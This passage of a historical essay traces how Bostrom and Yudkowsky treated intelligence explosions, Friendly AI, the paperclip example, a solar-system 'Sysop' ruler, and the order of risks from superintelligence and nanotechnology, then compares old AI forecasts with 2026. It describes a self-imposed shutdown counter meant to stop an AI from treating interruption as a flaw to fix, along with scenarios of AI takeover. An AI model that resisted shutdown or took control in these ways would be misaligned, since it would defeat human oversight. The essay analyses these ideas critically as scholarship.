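5. The activities that remain might involve no consciousness at all.

Suppose two groups start with equal resources. The hobbyists' resources grow by 1.5 per cent a year and their rivals' by 2 per cent. After a thousand years the hobbyists own less than 1 per cent of everything, although they are about three million times richer than when they started. Bostrom thought this might count as a "whimper", depending on how much potential was wasted. Without nearly perfect protection of property, the hobbyists could also lose their small share.

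Moravec had expected the same competition in space and hoped it would be fairly benign. Bostrom's version could end in Good's zombie world without any machine attacking anyone. The competition would also be hard to stop once it began, because a society that supported its hobbyists would fall behind one that didn't.

Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world with only one independent agent at the highest level. That agent might be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could, for example, tax those who had no hobbies. An authority strong enough to do this could also do great harm, and the same paper lists a misguided world government among the crunches and a repressive one among the shrieks.

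### The same explosion and many of the same promises

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, kept the idea of an intelligence explosion almost unchanged. He expected a superintelligence to design better hardware and improve its own source code, producing a still more advanced superintelligence. He thought it would be much harder to get from present machines to human level than from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days instead of years. Good had made a similar guess, that a superintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as one of ordinary human intelligence, and Bostrom gave little more evidence for his version than Good had.

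Good had compared the machine with one person at a time. Bostrom kept a similar definition, from an article he had published in 1998, but improved on it by adding that a superintelligence would possibly be better at research than all humans together. He thought large organisations and groups such as the scientific community did not qualify because they are too loosely connected to count as single minds and cannot, for example, hold a real-time conversation.

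Bostrom's superintelligence would end disease, ageing and poverty, upload people who wanted it, and revive people frozen after death. It would probably also develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. This is a much more definite answer to the nuclear danger than Good's summit conference of machines. But a government that expected its rival to have such weapons within days would have a strong reason to attack first. Drexler had found the same problem in an arms race between automated engineers.

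### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky changed more of his earlier view. In the 1990s he had told programmers to impose no fixed goals, because he expected a superintelligence to work out the right ones. In April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he told the extropians that he had planned to add a small paper on the subject to his design for a thinking machine, but the paper was now more than twice as long as the rest of the design.

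The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out that June. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The method had to keep working after the machine improved itself far beyond human level, so it could not rely on the machine being stupid or believing something false. He also assumed that nobody could restrain such a machine by force. In *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction, he wrote, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He accepted Vinge's view that confinement would fail, but thought designers could still make the machine want the right things.

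One of Yudkowsky's safeguards, which he called controlled ascent, has a young AI count the improvements it has made to itself since its programmers last checked it:

1. At 50,000 improvements, it stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers.
2. At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts itself down.
3. At 51,050, a separate piece of code shuts it down if it has not already done so.

The first two steps work through the machine's own goals. The value it places on further growth might drop from +1,000 to −100 and then to −10,000, because growth without outside guidance could make it unfriendly later. Yudkowsky thought that without this change in its goals, a more mature AI would see the interruption as something to fix.

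The counter gives every improvement equal weight, although one very good idea might change the machine more than 50,000 small ones. The first two steps work only if the AI already accepts the reasons for stopping. This is close to the docility Good had assumed in 1965, but Yudkowsky at least made the designers responsible for producing it while the machine was still weak.

### Why a cleverer machine need not be a kinder one

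In the 1998 debate, Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make park benches. By 2003 he had changed the example to paperclips and explained why greater intelligence would not change the machine's goal. If the machine considered making itself want to help people, it would judge that option by its current goal and reject it, because a helpful machine would make fewer paperclips. By the same reasoning, a machine that wants people to flourish would not turn itself into a paperclip maker.

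This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's old hope that a superintelligence would find the ultimate good and pursue it. It assumes, though, that the machine has one clear top goal. Bostrom conceded that people may not have such a goal, and he took this as a reason to build the machine with one. But a clearer and more stable goal makes it more important that the designers choose correctly, because a mistaken goal would be just as stable.

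In Bostrom's example of a mistake, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In a similar story by Yudkowsky, the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Wiener had made the same point earlier with "The Monkey's Paw", but neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky lists him in his references.

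Yudkowsky thought such stories proved less than they seemed to. They frighten people, he argued, only because everyone in the audience can see that the machine has behaved badly. If a machine fully understood how people make that judgement, it would not need a perfect one-line definition of friendliness. He wanted it to treat what its programmers said as evidence about the goal, so that it could correct their errors. But a machine could understand a judgement perfectly without acting on it, so the designers would still have to make it do so.

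The builders of a superintelligence would also have to decide what it should care about. Bostrom suggested asking it to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. In 1982, Good had proposed asking a machine about ethics, but Bostrom wanted the machine to have philanthropic values before anyone asked. Yudkowsky (2004) revised his own account of the goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He expected the new version to last until late June, but he had an unexpected insight after two days.

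Yudkowsky returned to the errors of designers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter for a book published in 2008. He recalled old magazine covers on which giant insects carried off women in torn dresses. An illustrator told that an insect would prefer other insects might reply that an advanced insect would see that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the insect would not want to make that change, which also counts against his own argument of the 1990s.

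In that chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the greatest danger was false confidence. Researchers might combine methods that work without understanding the whole, and wrongly feel sure that the result would be friendly. Not knowing how to build a friendly AI was not deadly, he wrote, as long as they knew that they did not know. Good's machine is a fair example of what worried Yudkowsky, because Good had expected to teach a vast artificial neural network by reward and punishment without needing to understand it in detail.

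### A ruler for the solar system

If the designers succeeded, Yudkowsky thought the machine would probably become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked, but any attempt to harm somebody would fail, as an illegal operation does on a computer. He described this as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

Yudkowsky preferred one such machine to many because he expected a world of independent superintelligences to contain an aggressor sooner or later. If one in fifty were an aggressor, a world of 35 superintelligences would more likely than not include at least one. Even perfect defences would not solve the problem, because somebody could torture captive minds behind them and nobody could get in to stop it.

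Yudkowsky imagined offering everyone a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the solar system for each person who left. His plan was far more generous than that of Moravec, who had wanted anyone who became superhuman to give up a pension and leave the planet. Yudkowsky left the final decision about the Sysop to the machine because he thought it depended on facts the programmers might not know.

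This gives the machine the role of ruler in its fullest form. Yudkowsky thought people fear concentrated power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that a designed mind would not necessarily share that tendency. That may be true, but a ruler can do harm without abusing its power, as the robots in "With Folded Hands" do even though they want nothing for themselves.

### One risk or two

Yudkowsky had wanted since 1999 to build a superintelligence before anybody could fight a war with nanotechnology. Bostrom made this preference part of a general policy, "differential technological development". He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial value, but could influence which technologies came first. In his view, they should slow down the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against other dangers.

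He counted superintelligence among those to speed up, dangerous as it was. In 2003 Bostrom gave the reason in a form that runs roughly as follows:

1. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it, so people will have to face its risk at some point.
2. A superintelligence that turned out well could remove the risk from nanotechnology.
3. Nanotechnology that turned out well would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence.
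4. If superintelligence comes first, people may therefore face only one risk. If nanotechnology comes first, they must survive both.
5. The safest course is therefore to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose nanotechnology has a 15 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 20 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first and then eliminates the risk from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, so the total risk is 32 per cent.

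The sum uses the same risk for superintelligence whether it comes before or after nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people could use the extra years to make superintelligence safer, but they would have to cut its risk below about 6 per cent to avoid raising the total. Yudkowsky expected the risk to rise instead. Nanotechnology would presumably provide a great deal of computing power, which he argued makes it easier to build an AI but no easier to make one friendly. With enough computing power, any good hacker might succeed in building an AI, or somebody might create one by accident.

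Bostrom allowed for an exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, and some people might think it important to reach superintelligence that way. But his list of shrieks includes an upload that makes itself superintelligent, takes over and prevents anyone else from following.

He also pointed out that dangerous nanotechnology would probably arrive before the defences against it. If the defences came ten years later at human speed, a superintelligence that worked a hundred times faster would cut the gap to about five weeks. It would bring the weapons sooner too, but people would be exposed for a much shorter time.

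The argument about order gives a better reason to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology than to develop it soon. If both could be delayed by fifty years, superintelligence could still come first. Haste needs a separate reason, such as a nanotechnology programme that nobody can slow down or the other dangers people face while they wait.

### What a delay would have to achieve

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky calculated in these writings how much safer a delay would have to make superintelligence to be worthwhile. The following calculation is a reconstruction with invented figures. Suppose all other dangers have a combined 0.5 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and a superintelligence built today has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would immediately and permanently end the other dangers.

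Building the machine today gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival. If people wait 20 years, they have a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving the wait (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905). If the machine then carries a risk *r*, their overall chance of survival is 0.905 × (1 − *r*), which is better than 80 per cent only if *r* is below about 11.6 per cent. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it removes more than two-fifths of the machine's risk.

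| Yearly risk from other dangers | Chance of lasting 20 years | The machine's risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 18.4% |
| 0.5% | 90.5% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 66.8% | No reduction would be enough |

The answer depends heavily on the yearly risk, which nobody knows. A risk of 0.5 per cent a year comes to about 39 per cent over a century. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he gave no time frame and included the danger from superintelligence itself, so his figure can't be used in the first column.

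The case for haste depends even more on the assumption that a successful machine would end every other danger. If it left those dangers unchanged, people would face them whether they waited or not, and any reduction in the machine's own risk would justify the delay. The calculation also assumes that nobody else builds a superintelligence during the delay.

Bostrom proposed as a rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. This rule considers only whether humanity survives, and he noticed that it might leave out something important, because over a billion people would die during a 20-year delay and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. He wrote that if a good future has to include most of the people now alive, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be a disaster. He left open whether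 it does, and therefore how bad a delay would be.

### Competition and Joy's "we"

Both writers kept the old argument that competition makes it very hard to stop technological development. Yudkowsky complained that Bill Joy kept saying "we" must give up dangerous technologies, as if humanity could decide anything together. If it could, he wrote, it could also end world hunger. He suggested that anyone who hoped to stop computing worldwide should first get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He expected a ban on AI to leave the field to countries and groups that cared less about safety, while computers kept getting faster.

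He also thought people would misjudge the odds of a ban. He imagined a plan with an alleged 5 per cent chance of avoiding all existential risk and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a danger that is 90 per cent likely to be fatal. Many people might prefer this plan to accepting a 20 per cent risk, although it would kill everybody more than 85 per cent of the time. The example is a useful warning about wishful thinking, but he chose the numbers, so they are not evidence of how well a real treaty would work.

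Vinge had argued that safety rules would slow a machine down and make it lose to a less careful rival. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness should take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of an AI. By that estimate, a team that needed ten years to build an ordinary machine would need eleven to build a friendly one, and differences in money or talent could easily matter more. But he had no working machine to measure. He also admitted that careless projects would gain a greater advantage once computing power was plentiful enough for trial and error to produce an AI. He thought humanity might then survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred.

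Bostrom was less consistent about what governments could do. He doubted that anybody could enforce a ban completely, but he also wanted a coalition of states to be ready to impose limits on nanotechnology everywhere, by force if necessary, until defences were in place. If a coalition could monitor every laboratory that might build assemblers, it could perhaps also monitor those that might build a superintelligence. He did not discuss this possibility, which would weaken his claim that people must eventually gamble on superintelligence, or at least give them more control over when.

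### Who quoted Good

In his paper, Good claimed that human survival depends on the machine, argued that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, and added the proviso that it must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted the argument and the proviso in 1993, but not the claim about survival. Later writers usually kept only the idea of an intelligence explosion.

| Work | Credits Good | Survival | Explosion | Docility |
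|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | No | Quoted | Quoted |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Not in the references | No | The idea, unquoted | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Not in the references | No | The idea, applied to uploads | No |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Not in the references | No | The idea, with an echo of the "last invention" | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Yes | No | Quoted | No |

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make", a phrase that clearly comes from Good, directly or indirectly. By then Good had replaced "survival" with "extinction" in his biographical note. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from Yudkowsky's institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins by crediting Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion.

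The 2013 quotation is the oddest, because Yudkowsky puts a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make" and leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Few people had worked harder than Yudkowsky on the problem that condition raises. He may have left it out because his paper was about how fast a machine could improve, and he explained there that whether this was good or bad depended on the machine's goals.

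Both writers had read Vinge, so they could easily have learned of the intelligence explosion from him without seeing the opening sentence of Good's paper, which says that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. No evidence settles whether they did, but it would explain why they compared the risks of building the machine with those of not building it and yet never cited Good.

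Others have misdated the warning that machines might destroy humanity. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman traces its "true origin" to Vinge's 1983 essay (Klainerman, 2026). But in the passage he quotes, Vinge claims that the world will pass beyond human understanding, which is a claim about prediction. Vinge named extinction as a possible result in 1993. Good had already mentioned "the extermination of the human race" in the lecture that IBM printed in 1959. The philosopher Luciano Floridi comes closer in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, where he dates the fear of such machines to Good in the 1960s, but this is still slightly late.

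Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works to cite on the global risks of AI. Good had complained in 1982 that "there is not very much written about ethical machines" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*). The literature was thin, but Wiener's article had appeared in *Science* in 1960.

### Borrowing and resemblance

Bostrom cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for the active shield, the sealed laboratory, and the difficulty of policing a technology that needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories. He presented an early version of his paper in April 2001 at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired. Drexler praised *Creating Friendly AI* in a comment printed at the front of it.

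Bostrom and Yudkowsky cited each other within a few months. Bostrom referred readers to the April version of Yudkowsky's work for more on badly programmed superintelligence. In June, Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's definition of existential risk from a version already in circulation, and noted that his subject was fourth on Bostrom's list of "bangs".

The link to Moravec's argument of 1988 is much weaker. Moravec had written that machines threaten human existence, but that a culture without them will eventually fall to some other danger. Bostrom's argument has almost the same structure, and he knew *Mind Children*, which he cites twice, among works on superintelligence and as a source on future computing power. But he does not cite it where he argues for building superintelligence early, and neither citation mentions Moravec's comparison of dangers. Bostrom may have remembered the passage, or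 met the idea on the extropians' list, where members had discussed Moravec for years. He may also have worked it out independently, since anyone who fears two dangers and thinks one could remove the other is likely to compare them.

Moravec relied on natural dangers such as viruses and asteroids, which are ninth and tenth on Bostrom's list of eleven bangs. Bostrom worried mainly about technologies that people would soon invent, which gave him a better reason to care about timing. If machines that felt nothing carried human culture through the galaxy, that culture would survive by Moravec's test, but Bostrom would have counted the outcome as an existential disaster.

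## The predicted arrival dates compared with 2026

The timing of superintelligence mattered to both Good, who wanted it to come early, and Bostrom, who wanted it to come before nanotechnology. Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all predicted dates.

| Author and year | What was to arrive | When | Years ahead | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | 16 | Missed |
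| Good, 1965 | A superintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | 35 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1993 | The first universal robots | 2000–2010 | 7–17 | Late |
| Moravec, 1993 | Robots with general human competence | 2030–2040 | 37–47 | Not yet due |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A brain's computing power for about $2,000 | About 2020 | 21 | Late |
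| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computers as intelligent as people | 2029 | 30 | Not yet due |

The publisher's note in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) traces the last date to his books of 1999 and 2005.

Good offered 1978 "for what it is worth" and did not derive it. He estimated a cost from the ten billion neurons in the human cortex and perhaps a hundred dendrites on each, but that reasoning does not yield a year.

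Vinge was more careful. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. So Vinge named specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on steady improvement in computer hardware. Most participants at the 1992 workshop he described accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, so it matters a great deal how Moravec reached it.

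### From a retina to a brain

In 1993 Moravec reasoned in three steps:

1. A computer would need about a billion computations a second to detect edges and motion as fast as a human retina does.
2. The whole brain needs about ten thousand times as much, or ten trillion a second.
3. Computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and would continue to do so for several decades.

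An average supercomputer at the time performed a billion computations a second. At Moravec's rate, a ten-thousandfold increase takes about 27 years, so an average supercomputer would match the brain around 2020. Computers cheap enough for robots would take longer.

Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), explained how he got the figure for the retina. The retina has about a million small regions, each making about ten detections a second. Efficient robot-vision software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, which gives a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000. Multiplying the retina's figure by this ratio gives 75 trillion instructions a second for the brain, which he rounded up to 100 trillion. His estimate for the brain had grown tenfold in six years, though his figure for the retina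 hadn't changed. At the rate of progress he assumed, however, a tenfold error moves the predicted date by less than seven years.

Anatomists can measure the weights and count the fibres in the optic nerve. The 100 instructions come from Moravec's experience of programming robots. He assumed that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and that past growth in hardware would continue. His largest assumption was that machines with enough computing power would acquire human abilities. He said it would count against this assumption if robots still could not master some animal or human skill once their computers matched the whole brain.

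Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that Deep Blue had one-thirtieth of a human brain's computing power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, so he took their near-equality as support for the estimate, though nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a strong tournament while running on a phone and searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Moravec's comparison therefore depended on the quality of chess software at least as much as on the power of the brain.

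The hardware came sooner than Moravec expected. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs nearly a thousand trillion low-precision operations a second, about a hundred times his 1993 estimate for the brain and ten times his 1999 one. Kurzweil set a higher target of 20,000 trillion a second. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a $1,500 graphics card sold in 2020, reached less than a hundredth of that. Vinge expected human-level software to need many false starts, and so to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain, which is roughly what happened if Moravec's figures are right.

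### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now does some of the hardest intellectual work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Twelve days after the release, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, another famous open question. An internal model had found it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

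Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions that September. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February.

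No public system meets Good's definition of a superintelligent machine, which requires it to far surpass the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between the ten best forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters. Alpöge also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis until, as quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

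However, an intelligence explosion could begin before any machine meets Good's definition if AI becomes better than people at designing AI. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent of research in six months is a large step in that direction, but it doesn't show whether each improvement will make the next one easier.

### Reasoning before housework

Moravec expected robots to acquire their abilities in roughly the order animals evolved them. He gave computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

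| Generation | New ability | Dates given in 1993 | MIPS, 1993 version | MIPS, 1999 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Finding its way and handling objects | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second | Learning on the job | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Third | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Fourth | Reasoning | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

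In the 1993 version, the fourth generation gets less than a third of his own estimate for the brain, although he calls it "human-class".

Computers without bodies already do much of the reasoning that Moravec assigned to his fourth generation of robots, while his first generation is more than fifteen years late. He expected person-sized robots by 2010 that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, and these are still rare in homes. Shops do sell the small robot vacuum cleaner he described in 1999, which fits under furniture and empties itself at a docking station, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities.

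This supports part of Moravec's own analysis. He wrote in 1993 that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting. He argued that people find reasoning hard only because abstract thought has been evolving for perhaps less than 100,000 years, while seeing and moving have been evolving for hundreds of millions. He also expected reasoning programs to improve separately and be added to the robots later. He was wrong to expect the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robotics. Language models learned a great deal about the world from text, without moving through the world themselves.

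The order of arrival matters for the claim that machines could save humanity. A machine can give advice without a robotic body, but it needs capable robots to replace human labour, and so does the long retirement Moravec imagined for humanity. The machines he expected to succeed us need robots most, because AI that depends on people to maintain its power stations could not carry on human culture after the last person had died.

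### How past forecasts have done

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. Over a third of the forecasts placed it 15 to 25 years after they were made, and forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern. Experts disagreed about as widely as non-experts did. Good's guess of 1978, made 16 years ahead, fits the pattern. Moravec and Kurzweil put human-level machines at least 30 years away, which suggests that they were relying on their projections of hardware progress.

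Armstrong and colleagues distinguished "grind", which people can achieve with enough effort and money, from insight. Faster chips come largely from grind, so their arrival is fairly predictable. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone could predict when that would happen. They thought forecasts of AI's arrival would be much less reliable if building it was as hard as that. Twelve years later, AI helped to find the proof. Some of what people call insight now comes from computers, which makes the line between insight and grind less clear, though building the AI may still have taken insight.

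Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers judge 172 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about the year 2009. The volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this record impressive, because many of the statements were quite specific. But a review that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 127 correct predictions out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised readers to trust his model of computing trends more than his personal judgement.

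Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas Good overestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public and people with strong general forecasting records had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Good's failed dates are therefore a poor reason to assume that every early date is wrong.

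### Forecasts that present the future as settled

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about when and whether AI will transform society are mainly about history and philosophy. They focus on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and, if so, whether people could recognise it; how far ahead anyone can usefully predict; and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. Knowing how computers work does not settle any of these. They distinguish writers who call the transformation likely, such as Bostrom, from those who call it inevitable, such as Vinge and Kurzweil.

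One example is the historian Henry Adams, who proposed a law of acceleration based on the growth of coal extraction and later extended it to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His date was surprisingly close to a period of very rapid progress, but coal output gave him no good reason to expect it.

Fisher and Severini also warn that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that think human-level AI is certain to come have a strong reason to get it first. If it does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

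Moravec could answer that the most definite part of his forecast, on hardware, was also the most accurate. Sceptics have also relied on curves that proved wrong. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

A forecast that came true may still have been self-fulfilling, since chipmakers used Moore's law as a target for years. But belief alone was not enough. The researchers Darrach interviewed in 1970 expected a machine of human intelligence within 15 years. Robotics researchers' computers then ran about a million instructions a second, which Moravec estimated in 1993 was ten million times too slow. Competition probably sped up AI once the hardware was available, but it could not have done much before then.

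The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, expects AI that learns from people to do no better than people where nobody has good information about the right outcome. The successes in mathematics do not answer this doubt, because the political advice that Good wanted from his machine is much harder to check than a proof, which a computer can verify, or code, which programmers can test.

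### Sixty-one years without the machine

Good's machine was not built by 2000, and humanity has survived. This refutes his claim about survival if he meant that disaster was certain within a few decades, but he never said how soon the disaster would come.

If the danger gave humanity a constant 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving the 61 years from 1965 to 2026 would be 0.99⁶¹, or about 54 per cent. But if the same annual risk continued, humanity would almost certainly go extinct in the long run.

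| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of lasting 61 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

Survival is therefore good evidence against a risk of 5 or 10 per cent a year, but weak evidence against 1 per cent. Someone who thought in 1965 that annual risks of 0.1 and 1 per cent were equally likely should now give 1 per cent a probability of about 37 per cent, down from 50. That change may be too large, because nobody would have been left to observe the outcome if humanity had not survived.

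Near-disasters are better evidence about the risk of nuclear war than survival alone. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Such incidents suggest that the yearly risk of nuclear war was not tiny. But Good's sentence is about extinction, and that risk was lower because many people would probably have survived even a large nuclear war.

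If the risk was 1 per cent a year, humanity had an 88 per cent chance of lasting from 1965 until 1978, when Good had first expected the machine, but only a 54 per cent chance of lasting until 2026. A safe machine that ended the danger in 1978 would therefore have been worth having. But on Moravec's estimates, computers were far too slow for anyone to have built one by then, even if people had followed Good's advice urgently.
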